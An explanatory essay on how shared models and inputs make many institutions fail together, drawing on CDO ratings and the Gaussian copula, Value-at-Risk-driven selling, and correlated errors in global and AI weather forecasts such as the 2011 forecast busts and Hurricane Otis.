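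In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) followed 916 CDOs of all kinds issued between 1997 and 2007. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the CDOs' AAA ratings were intact, and 31.2% had fallen to CC, a grade close to default. Among mortgage CDOs, the agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches.

### Did the formula cause the crisis?

A 2009 article in *Wired* blamed the crisis on "the formula that killed Wall Street" and on David Li, who had introduced a version of the copula that models when companies default as well as whether they do. MacKenzie and Spears took their title from the article, but they reject most of the charge in a companion piece, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014). The rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version, and the switch made little difference. The trading desks that used copulas most intensively,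 for CDOs of company debt, lost sums on the order of a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The losses that nearly destroyed banks came from mortgage CDOs, most of which those desks did not handle.

We can use the formula to check how much of the failure came from its inputs. The table below gives the chance that at least 56% of the BBB tranches in a large pool default, first with S&P's assumed default probability and then with one about ten times higher.

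| Chance of default for each tranche | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.488% | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 660 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 36 |

This rough calculation suggests that correcting the correlation alone would not have been enough. The default probabilities were also much too low, because S&P had fitted them to the same calm period. With both inputs corrected, the outcome is bad but not exceptional under the same Gaussian formula. The joint normal distribution's lack of tail dependence is a real weakness, but the inputs seem to have caused more of the damage.

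In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. Mortgage CDOs were the largest single category, but they accounted for only $290 billion, about a fifth of the total. Falling house prices, rising unemployment and careless lending would have caused large losses whatever correlation the rating agencies had assumed.

### Warnings in 2005 and 2006

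The copula had already played a part in a smaller crisis. Many hedge funds had sold insurance against losses on the bottom tranches of standard pools of company debt and bought insurance on the mezzanine tranches. They used the model to choose the amounts so that their gains and losses would cancel if the fear of default rose generally. But trouble at only one or two companies would still hurt the bottom tranche and leave the mezzanine tranche almost unaffected. In terms of the model, the funds would lose money if correlation fell.

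On 5 May 2005, S&P cut General Motors and Ford to junk. Traders told MacKenzie and Spears that a large hedge fund then closed its position, which moved prices against everyone who held the same position. Others closed theirs too and pushed prices further. Several hedge funds and some banks took large losses, though none failed spectacularly. On some days, no correlation value in the standard models reproduced market prices.

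Newspaper reports blamed blind faith in the model. One trader disputed this, saying everyone knew the position was hedged only as long as nothing else changed. If he was right, the funds failed together because they held the same position, and a better model might not have saved them.

Banks kept using the copula after 2005, mainly for accounting reasons, although many of their modellers disliked it. Traders wanted to book the expected profit of a five- or ten-year deal immediately because their bonuses depended on it, and auditors were more willing to accept the figure if it came from the market's standard model. A monthly service also compared each bank's valuations with the average of the others, so a bank with a better but unusual model would have looked wrong. J.P. Morgan, whose modellers had developed the standard version, adopted it for its own valuations a year later because everyone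 else was using it.

Specialists also published objections. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, point to their own warnings from 2006 and to a conference that year, hosted by the bank Merrill Lynch, called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas". The market used a single correlation in place of the 7,750 pairwise correlations in a pool of 125 companies. Traders still needed a different value for each tranche of the same pool, even though the number was supposed to describe the whole pool. The standard version also occasionally implied negative losses, which are impossible. Models that avoided these contradictions already showed a distinct chance that a large part of the economy would default together.

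Brigo and colleagues are modellers defending their profession, but the publication dates support them. Their warnings were about company debt, though. They think the problem with mortgage CDOs lay more in the data, which were sometimes distorted by fraud. They had seen the documents for one huge pool in which more than 2% of the properties were of unknown type. MacKenzie found no one who clearly foresaw what the 0.3 assumption would do to mortgage CDOs. The closest warning came in a 2003 article, which said that the agencies understated correlation and ignored how it can rise in a downturn. So many specialists knew that the formula was crude, but hardly anyone seems to have warned about the 0.3 assumption, which did more harm than any other input.

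### What the agencies' incentives added

The bank that created a CDO also paid for its rating. It had free access to the agencies' software, so it often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. If an agency was too strict, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

Banks also used the software to search for securities whose risks it underestimated. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large AAA tranche. The highest-yielding securities are generally those that investors consider riskiest. A model's underestimates and overestimates of risk partly cancel in a pool of securities chosen at random, but not in a pool chosen for having underestimated risks. A public model used to decide what people may buy can therefore perform much worse in use than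 in testing.

Griffin and Tang found that one of the three main agencies, which they do not name, also gave AAA ratings to a larger share of the average CDO than its own model justified. They rebuilt the model as a simple Gaussian copula, using the agency's average inputs, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. Under the agency's model, 63.4% of the average CDO qualified for AAA, but the agency gave AAA to 75.5%. The additions were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the least AAA under the model, where the average share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%. The experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and other features that agencies say they consider explained very little of the additions, and CDOs with larger additions were more likely to be downgraded later.

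The agency also departed from its published default standards. According to the paper's abstract, 91.2% of the AAA notes issued before April 2007 met only the AA standard (the figure in the detailed results is slightly above 92%). From that month on, more than 90% of new ratings complied, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about 20% less.

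The shared model's assumptions about mortgages explain the failure of mortgage CDOs better than greed does. The agency's additions made ratings worse in general, but they can't explain why mortgage CDOs did so much worse than other types. The additions averaged 16.0 percentage points for CDOs of company loans and only 8.1 for mortgage CDOs, yet by July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 30.0% of the AAA tranches in the first group and 78.6% in the second.

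MacKenzie has another reason to doubt that fees explain everything. The agencies also rated CDOs made from tranches of other company-debt CDOs, and banks paid for those ratings too. For these, a single group handled both layers, analysed the underlying companies directly and counted diversification only once. This suggests that the division of labour inside the agencies also mattered. He does not rule out that the agencies bent to commercial pressure, since internal emails released by the US Senate in 2010 show concern about market share and some private doubts about ratings.

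### Why the losses threatened the banks

A wrong rating does more damage to an investor who has borrowed. Suppose a senior tranche loses 16% of its value, as in the worked example. A pension fund that bought $100 of it with its own money loses $16. A bank that put in $5 and borrowed $95 loses its $5 and owes $11 more than the tranche is worth. Because the capital rules relied on ratings, a mistaken AAA grade increased the bank's leverage as well as its loss, by letting it hold less capital against a tranche that looked safe.

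CDOs were meant to spread risk among many investors, but the banks that made them kept many of the largest and supposedly safest tranches or insured them with companies such as AIG. Few outsiders wanted these tranches because they paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate. Mortgage CDOs cost Citigroup $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. Contracts that insured mortgage securities added to the losses because investors could trade contracts covering several times the value of the original securities.

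The best evidence that the belief in low correlation was sincere comes from a trading group at Morgan Stanley, which had no rating fees to earn. The group correctly expected trouble in the mortgage market and had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. But between September 2006 and January 2007 it also took on the risk of the top tranches of mortgage CDOs, wrongly believing they would survive, and lost $9 billion.

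### A coding error at Moody's

A simple programming error can also reach many investors. In 2006, Moody's began to rate constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), funds that used investors' money to back insurance against company defaults. A fund could sell insurance covering up to 15 times the money it held. After a loss, it increased its leverage, on the theory that the price of insurance would return to normal and the fund would recover the loss.

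The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) reported that a Moody's analyst found the fault in January 2007 while trying to explain why the agency's model and an investment bank's model gave different results. The fault had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (steps on the rating scale) for eleven issuers, whose notes totalled just under $1 billion. Moody's corrected the program in February, but in April a committee voted to leave the ratings unchanged, partly to protect the agency's reputation. One member had written that he would rather accept lenient assumptions than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's began to downgrade the notes in January 2008 without mentioning the error, and investors learned of it only when the *Financial Times* reported it that May.

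The coding error in Moody's model was probably not the main reason CPDOs failed. Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, tested both Moody's model and S&P's, which had no known coding error of any importance. They started S&P's model in March 2007, when insuring a standard set of companies cost 0.32% of the insured amount a year. The cost never rose above 1.02% in 10 million simulated years, but the actual cost reached 1.45% within eleven months. Moody's model did no better, even after Gordy and Willemann tried to undo the changes that Moody's had reportedly made to offset the effect of correcting its error. Costs in late 2007 were similar to those of 2002, so both models had given almost no probability to conditions that had occurred only five years earlier.

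Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, had not rated the first CPDOs, and both publicly criticised the AAA ratings before the crisis. DBRS considered BBB equally justifiable. Investors could therefore have found a dissenting forecast. Comparing the two agencies that gave the top ratings would have helped little because both models assumed calm markets, although it might have exposed the coding error, which only Moody's had made.

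## Shared risk limits: Value-at-Risk and simultaneous selling

Shared risk limits can make many institutions sell the same assets within days. They can therefore do damage much faster than mistaken credit ratings, which misled investors for years before the losses appeared.

Many of these limits use Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $1 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how large those worse losses will be. Capon (2001), in *Institutional Investor* magazine, traces the measure to the early 1990s, when American regulators began asking banks how much they could lose in a day.

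### How a limit turns a forecast into an order to sell

Suppose a bank owns shares whose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The price then falls by more than 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred. Traders call the standard deviation of price changes "volatility", so:

VaR at 99% = 2.33 × volatility × value of the position

A bank with a VaR limit of $2.33 million can hold up to $100 million of shares when its model forecasts volatility of 1% a day. If the forecast rises to 1.5%, the VaR of those shares rises to about $3.5 million, and the bank must cut its position to about $67 million. The limit therefore forces it to sell about $33 million of shares, whatever its traders think of them.

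One bank could probably make this sale without moving the price much. But twenty banks with the same position, limit and forecast have to sell $667 million in total, perhaps on the same morning. If their sales push volatility up to 1.8%, each may hold only $56 million, and together they must sell another $222 million. Losses also lower a bank's limit if it is set as a share of capital. If a bank loses a tenth of its capital, its limit falls to $2.1 million, and it may hold only $60 million of shares even at a volatility of 1.5%.

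None of this happens if the banks' positions offset one another. Suppose ten of the twenty own the shares and the other ten have bet against them by selling borrowed shares, which they must eventually buy back. Higher volatility then makes the first ten sell $333 million of shares and the other ten buy the same amount, so the two groups can trade with each other.

The twenty forecasts of 1.5% also share a bias. Each left out the effect of the other banks' sales, so all are 0.3 percentage points too low when volatility reaches 1.8%. The bias would remain even if every bank had written its own model from its own data, as long as each model assumed that banks' trading does not affect the market.

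### Risk that depends on the forecast

Danielsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, contrasts markets with the weather. Taking an umbrella because rain is forecast doesn't change the chance of rain. But if many investors conclude that the market has become riskier, their attempts to protect themselves can make it riskier.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe a mathematical model of this feedback. Banks buy a risky asset, and their VaR may not exceed their capital. They trade with value investors, who buy more when the price falls but whose demand also changes at random. The volatility that banks expect determines how much they buy, and their trading helps determine actual volatility. The solution is the level at which expected and actual volatility are equal, so these banks forecast risk correctly. They also have no dislike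 of risk, so any volatility they add comes from the limits alone. The solution is:

volatility = fundamental volatility × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x)

Fundamental volatility is what the asset would have if there were no banks. The quantity x compares the size of the value investors with the banks' capital, so it rises as capital runs down, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral. In the paper's illustration, fundamental volatility is 40% a year and x is 12.5 divided by the banks' capital. The formula then gives:

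| Banks' capital (model units) | Volatility |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 11% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 0 | 40% |

Banks with plenty of capital steady the market, because they have room under their limits to buy when others sell. As their capital falls from 20 to 5, volatility rises fivefold. With even less capital, the banks become too small to affect the market much, and volatility returns toward 40%. The numbers are illustrative, but Danielsson and colleagues report that almost any other settings produce the same rise and fall in volatility. In a version with two unrelated assets, changes in the banks' capital also make the prices correlated, because the banks trade both.

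A quiet market can lead many forecasters to underestimate risk at the same time. VaR estimates based on recent prices are low while banks have plenty of capital, which encourages the banks to buy more with borrowed money. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that models of this kind tend to underestimate risk in calm markets and overestimate it in crises.

In earlier simulations by the same three economists, VaR limits had no steadying effect on average. Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin's *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (2001) found that price slumps were deeper and longer with limits than without them. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (2004) found that the limits lowered prices, raised volatility and reduced opportunities to trade, especially in crises. But the results depend on the assumptions. Leippold, Trojani and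 Vanini's *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation* (2006) modelled banks that anticipate the limits, and found that the limits could either raise or lower share volatility.

### Persaud's warning

In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000), Avinash Persaud, then head of research at State Street Bank, argued that investors tend to follow one another and that risk limits tied to market prices make this more dangerous.

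Persaud's lecture *The folly of Value-at-Risk* (2002) explained how investors come to hold the same positions. Fund managers use much the same data, usually covering five years or more, to look for assets that earned high returns and did not move together. Because their risk budgets are also similar, they choose similar portfolios, and their buying makes those assets overpriced. When bad news arrives, they all sell, so these previously uncorrelated assets fall together.

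His main example is Asian currencies, which in the mid-1990s offered some high returns and had little correlation with European currencies. In the first half of 1998 they had the worst returns, the highest volatility and the highest correlations of the currencies he compared. This fits his theory but doesn't establish it, because an economic crisis across Asia would also have made the region's currencies fall together.

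### The 1987 crash and Long-Term Capital Management

In October 1987, many American funds shared a trading rule called portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares as prices fall and buying them as prices rise. According to *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002), about $100 billion was invested under such programs, around 3% of the market's value. Share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The programs called for sales of $12 billion, but the funds had sold only $4 billion, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when the market crashed on Monday.

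The role of portfolio insurance in the 1987 crash remains disputed. *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (Jorion, 2002) cites a comparison of 23 national markets. The five in which investors used portfolio insurance fell less on average than the other 18. Danielsson objects that prices in other countries follow American prices, in which case selling in New York could have caused the falls abroad too.

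In 1998 the institutions mainly had a trading position in common. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund. It bought bonds that were hard to sell and paid slightly more interest, and bet against similar bonds that were easy to sell, expecting the price gap to close. Danielsson and Shin write that LTCM's success attracted imitators among other hedge funds and the trading desks of investment banks. The imitators' purchases narrowed the gaps, and calm markets encouraged them to borrow more.

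On 6 July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk, which had made similar trades. As traders sold these positions, prices moved against everyone else who held them. Russia defaulted on its government bonds in August, and investors rushed into the safest bonds, which further widened the price gaps between those bonds and riskier ones. Lenders made margin calls, demanding more cash as security, and funds that didn't have the cash had to sell.

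When funds borrow, small losses can force large sales. Suppose lenders let a fund hold $20 of bonds for each $1 of its own money. A 1% fall in price leaves it with $0.80 of its own money and $19.80 of bonds. It may now hold only $16 of bonds, so it must sell 19% of its holdings. Other funds at the same limit would have to do the same, even if their forecasting models were quite different.

VaR limits may still have contributed through the lenders. Capon notes that hedge funds borrow from investment banks that use such limits, and that a bank is unlikely to lend to a fund in a market where it is telling its own traders to cut their positions. Danielsson and Shin do not measure how much of the price movement in 1998 came from forced sales, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

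### Quantitative funds in August 2007

For a few days in August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily while most other investors noticed nothing unusual. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a similar but simple strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing American shares and bet an equal amount against the best-performing ones, which should have protected it from general market movements.

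| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% over three days, a loss of 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 volatility. Actual funds had borrowed to multiply their returns, and the press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable ones.

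Khandani and Lo hypothesize that at least one large fund or trading desk sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on loans. Other funds had built overlapping portfolios by similar methods, so they lost money too. Many cut their positions to reduce risk, which deepened the losses and left them with less to gain from the rebound. An investor who kept the simulated portfolio for all four days would have lost 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for one who sold half of it on the evening of 9 August.

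The rebound is good evidence that forced sales had moved the prices, since bad news about the companies would hardly have reversed in a day. In a sequel with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades. Their simulations suggested that the selling began earlier, with a short wave on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also inferred that market-makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew money, starting on 8 August.

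These funds shared a method, which gave them similar positions, and their risk limits then made them sell together. The method alone had done no harm in August 1998, when far less money followed such strategies and the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. As more funds adopted them, profits shrank. The simulated strategy earned 1.38% a day before costs in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, so funds had to borrow more to earn the same return.

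### Evidence that banks did not move together

The main evidence against a vicious circle of VaR limits comes from commercial banks. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses the daily trading results and VaR forecasts of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Banks with the same positions would have gained and lost on the same days, but the correlations between these banks' results were mostly below 0.2, even during the turmoil of August to October 1998. The average was 0.12, according to Jorion. By the averaging formula, six equally volatile banks with that correlation spread risk about as well as 3.8 unrelated ones. The VaR forecasts showed no common pattern either, and their correlations were negative as often as positive.

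Over five-day periods, however, the correlations of the same banks' trading results roughly doubled, which would reduce the 3.8 to about 2.7. Almost all the losses that exceeded VaR came in those same three months of 1998, so the banks' worst forecast errors clustered in time even though their daily results had little correlation.

During those months, the banks' VaR forecasts were between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the previous three months. For four of the five banks whose losses had exceeded VaR, a simple statistical model of recent trading results gave increases of 80% to 250%. The banks' forecasts probably changed so little because their models reacted slowly. VaR can also stay steady because a bank sells to remain within its limit, as in the example of the twenty banks, where each has a VaR of $2.33 million before volatility rises and again after it has sold a third of its shares.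 But if the six American banks had cut their positions in line with the danger, their trading results would not have become so much more volatile. If their models did react slowly, this made their forecasts fail together but also spared the banks from forced selling.

Jorion gives further reasons to doubt that capital rules caused the panic of 1998. Since the end of 1997, the rules had let commercial banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. But the rules did not apply to hedge funds or investment banks, and commercial banks held far more capital than the rules required.

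The requirement also moves slowly. It is the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR of the past 60 trading days. If VaR jumps by 50% and stays there, the requirement rises by less than 1% on the first day and takes 60 trading days to rise by the full 50%. VaR must use at least a year of data. If daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2% after a calm year, a model that gives equal weight to the past 250 days estimates volatility at only 1.11% a month later.

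This is a strong defence of the capital rules, but it doesn't cover margin calls, which can force a fund to sell within a day. Jorion (2005), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, again found low correlations, this time in the quarterly trading revenues of American banks. His data do not cover the hedge funds that suffered most in 1998 and 2007.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, tested how similar banks' models were by giving 17 banks identical imaginary portfolios. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that, for the portfolio that combined all the others, the banks' models implied capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Most of the variation came from choices the rules left to the banks, such as how many years of data to use.

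These banks were clearly not all using the same model, but they could still sell at the same time. Suppose one bank's model estimates volatility at 1% and another's at 2%, and each bank is at its limit. If both estimates rise by half, both banks must sell a third of their shares. The Committee's test lasted two weeks and compared the levels of the banks' estimates, so it can't show how closely they would rise together in a crisis. The differences in data are more encouraging, because a model that uses one year of data reacts faster than one that uses four, which would spread the sales over time.

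### Comparable models or diverse ones

Regulators have reasons to want banks' models to be both comparable and diverse. If two banks with the same portfolio report capital needs that differ threefold, investors have little reason to trust either figure, and a bank can gain an advantage by choosing a lenient model. But the Basel Committee acknowledged that banks could add to instability if they all modelled risk in the same way.

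The Committee mainly chose comparability. In October 2013 it proposed to fix the data period and several other settings, and to bar banks from using their own models for some of the complex credit products that had failed in the crisis. It also proposed to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed a chosen threshold.

The final standard, which the Committee published in 2016 and revised in 2019, uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, this equals 2.34 × volatility × the value of the position, almost the same as VaR at 99%. Expected shortfall gives more weight to extreme losses, but a limit based on it would still force sales when estimated volatility rises. Banks must also calibrate the measure to a past period of stress, which probably does more to prevent simultaneous selling because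 the measure should then rise less when a new crisis begins.

The Committee's 2017 reforms require a bank that uses its own models to count its risks as at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. This floor reduces the benefit of lenient models, but it also makes all the banks at the floor depend on the same formulas.

Regulators can also suspend the rule that forces the sales, without changing the models. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin cite this as a sign that regulators recognised the danger of forced selling.

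Danielsson describes a theoretical model in which tight risk limits can leave a market with no price at which every seller finds a buyer. The only way to rule this out is to permanently exempt some institutions from the limits, but they are then free to take the excessive risks that the limits are meant to prevent.

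## Shared observations and starting conditions: the global weather models

Weather centres can fail together even though each writes its own model, because they depend on much the same observations of the atmosphere. Their failures are easier to study than banks' failures, because acting on a forecast doesn't change the weather. Forecasters also learn within days whether they were right, so they have thousands of past forecasts to examine.

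### How a forecast reaches its users

A forecast usually goes through five stages:

1. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys, radars and satellites measure the atmosphere. Countries exchange many of these measurements, so the large centres work from similar data.
2. Each centre estimates the present state of the whole atmosphere, which meteorologists call data assimilation. It starts with its own forecast from a few hours earlier, the "first guess", and adjusts this toward the new observations. It gives reliable observations more weight and rejects those that differ too much from the first guess. The result is the "analysis".
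3. A model calculates how that state will change. Physics-based models use equations for moving air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another.
4. The centre repeats the run from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in the analysis grow. An error that doubles every two days is eight times as large after six. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs an ensemble of 50 members in this way. If they diverge widely, the forecast is uncertain.
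5. National services and companies adapt the output. Some run a more detailed model of their own region and take its starting conditions from the global model. Others correct the global forecast for local conditions and then sell it or put it in an app.

Only a few centres carry out the middle three stages for the whole globe. The best known are ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the national centres of the United States, Canada and Japan. Regional forecasting systems in many countries start from the American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), according to *Why did numerical weather forecasting systems fail to predict the Hurricane Otis's development?* (Guillermo-Montiel, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2024). An airline, an electricity trader and a phone app may therefore buy forecasts from three companies that all begin with the same global run. Local adjustments can account for the height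 of a hill, but they will rarely correct the position of a storm that the global model has misplaced.

### April 2011: five centres fail together

The accuracy of six-day forecasts that started around 10 April 2011 dropped sharply at five global centres, namely ECMWF, the British Met Office, and the American, Canadian and Japanese centres. The Met Office recovered first. *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) compared the centres' forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that steer the weather. Forecasts were scored by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal, which usually fluctuated around 80%.

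Rodwell calls a forecast a "bust" if its score is below 40% and its typical error exceeds 60 metres. ECMWF had around 70 busts a year in 1990 and about 5 in 2011.

The cause probably lay over North America. When Rodwell's team averaged the starting conditions of 584 busts from 1989 to 2010, they found a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains, with warm, moist, unstable air to its east. Such air feeds large clusters of thunderstorms, which slow the trough as it moves east. Errors in forecasting the trough and storms then grow as they travel across the Atlantic. In 84 later forecasts that started from this pattern, ECMWF's errors over western Europe were about 30% larger than usual.

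Rodwell (2012), in *A case study of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe*, then tested whether the models or their starting conditions had caused the failure of 10 April. ECMWF's model reproduced the Met Office's smaller errors when it started from the Met Office's analysis, and the Met Office's model reproduced ECMWF's larger errors when it started from ECMWF's analysis. The starting conditions therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of model. Rodwell warns that almost any change to an unusually bad forecast tends to improve it by chance. That could explain why ECMWF's forecast improved, but not why the Met Office's got worse.

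The observations had gaps where they mattered most. Airliners appear to have flown around one of two large storm clusters, so no aircraft data came from there. ECMWF's system rejected satellite measurements because of thick cloud, and the balloon stations were too far apart to resolve the storms. Rodwell examined only ECMWF's system, but other centres presumably had the same gaps, since they couldn't use measurements that nobody had made either.

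The five centres may not have made the same error. When the atmosphere is this sensitive, five unrelated small errors can each ruin a six-day forecast. Rodwell compared the centres' scores but not the correlations between their error maps, so we know that the centres failed together but not how similar their errors were. If the errors differed, averaging the five forecasts would still have helped.

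Users also had some warning, because the members of ECMWF's ensemble diverged more than usual around 10 April. The two members with the smallest errors over Europe started from essentially the same adjustment to the analysis, while two that started from the opposite adjustment ranked last and sixth from last.

*Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) extends this work to six-day forecasts from 1979 to 2023, all produced for ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Very poor forecasts became rarer over time and very good ones more common, which is consistent with more and better observations. Very poor forecasts occurred more often in the warm season.

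Rodwell linked busts to a high-pressure "block" over northern Europe, but the 2026 paper finds such blocks mainly in very good forecasts. Both could be right if a block is hard to predict before it forms and easy to predict afterwards. In support of this, the paper finds that changes from one large-scale weather pattern to another came later in the poor forecasts than in the good ones. But the paper covers a single forecasting system, so it can't show how often several centres fail together.

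Observations over the United States therefore affect European forecasts. In 2025 a staff shortage led the US National Weather Service to suspend or reduce balloon launches at several stations, including some on the Great Plains and near the Great Lakes. The 2011 case is a reason to expect some harm to European forecasts, but it does not show how much. Balloons were already too sparse to resolve the storms, and the centres have many other sources of data.

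### Hurricane Otis: agreement without warning

In October 2023, the models' forecasts for Hurricane Otis showed almost no uncertainty, and all were wrong. Otis hit the Mexican coast near Acapulco and directly killed 52 people, according to the *2023 Eastern North Pacific Hurricane Season Summary Table* from the National Hurricane Center, the American agency that forecasts hurricanes in the region. Hurricanes range from category 1 to category 5, the strongest. The center's forecasts changed as follows, according to Guillermo-Montiel and colleagues, Moody's *Otis Becomes Mexico's Strongest Landfalling Pacific Hurricane on Record*, the Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification* (2023) and the center's *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023).

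| Time (UTC) | Forecast or event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 October, 03:00 | The center expects a tropical storm, weaker than a hurricane, at landfall |
| 24 October, 03:00 | It expects a tropical storm close to hurricane strength |
| 24 October, 09:00 | It issues a hurricane warning but expects only category 1 |
| 24 October, 15:00 | Otis is still a tropical storm |
| 25 October, 00:00 | The center raises the forecast to category 5 |
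| 25 October, 06:25 | Otis makes landfall at category 5 |

Early on 24 October, according to Moody's, no global or specialised hurricane model showed that Otis was about to intensify rapidly. Only a few members of the ECMWF and GFS ensembles had the storm reaching even category 1 before landfall. FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?* quotes hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross, who stressed that forecasters had not chosen a middle course between strong and weak predictions. No model predicted anything close to what happened. People in Acapulco therefore had little more than six hours' notice of a category 5 hurricane.

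Part of the failure came from a shared starting point. Mexico's national weather service and a research institute at its national university each ran a regional model that started from GFS data, and both models kept Otis over the ocean for days without moving it toward the coast. Guillermo-Montiel and colleagues built a similar regional model, which failed in the same way when they started it from GFS data. When they started it from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, the hurricane developed. The GFS data had more favourable humidity and sea temperatures, but winds that changed too strongly with height kept the storm from organising.

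Better starting conditions solved only part of the problem. No run captured the rapid intensification, even when the team varied the treatment of clouds, used grids of 15, 10 and 5 kilometres, and added a simplified ocean. ERA5 is also released about five days late, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. The two Mexican forecasts thus shared faulty starting conditions, but models that started from other data also failed to predict a category 5 storm.

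Estimates of the storm's current strength, based on satellite images, were also far too low. Forecasters learned its real strength only when an aircraft flew through the eye twice on 24 October, less than twelve hours before landfall. An earlier flight that day would probably have helped more than another model that relied on the same satellite estimates.

### What combining models gains

Forecasters commonly combine several models in a multi-model ensemble to protect against any one model's mistakes. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit for temperature forecasts at sites around the United Kingdom between November 2024 and January 2025. They used a detailed regional model from the Met Office and two ECMWF models, one physics-based and one AI (AIFS).

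Their score extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature, by adding up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities at every possible threshold. Lower is again better. For a blend of two models with weights w₁ and w₂:

score of the blend = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ − w₁ × w₂ × D

D measures how much the two forecasts differ, so this is Krogh and Vedelsby's relation for whole probability distributions. Suppose one model scores 1.0, a weaker one scores 1.2, and the better model gets 80% of the weight. If D is 0.6, the blend scores 0.94 and beats both. If D is 0.2, the blend scores 1.01, which is slightly worse than the first model alone.

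In the British test, a blend of the Met Office's model and AIFS beat the better of the two on each of the five days. A blend of all three models did better still. Nkuiate and colleagues chose which model got 80% of the weight using scores from the test period itself, so the gain is probably slightly larger than a forecaster would get in practice.

Two days ahead, the differences between the Met Office's model and AIFS lowered their blend's score by about 12%. The reduction was 11% for the Met Office's model and ECMWF's physics-based model, and 9% for the two ECMWF models. The ECMWF models are related because AIFS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made with its physics-based model. But 9% is not far below 12%, so even these two models make usefully different errors. Their blend did worse mainly because it lacked the Met Office's model, the most accurate of the three for the first four days.

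Blends also forecast hurricane paths well. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that the leading blends were the best models in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025. The best single model, ECMWF's, had about 5% less skill at most forecast times.

In 2025, the center's first season using AI models in its operations, the ensemble average from a single AI model, Google DeepMind's, slightly outperformed both the blends and the center's official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern North Pacific, where the official track forecasts beat nearly all the models that year, DeepMind's model excelled from two to five days ahead.

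This is an improvement, but it gives every forecaster a reason to depend on the same model. Under the formula for blends, a much weaker second model improves the average score only if its errors are very different from the best model's, so a service that looks only at average accuracy may drop it. The second model could still be valuable on the rare occasion when the best one fails.

### What AI models learn from ERA5

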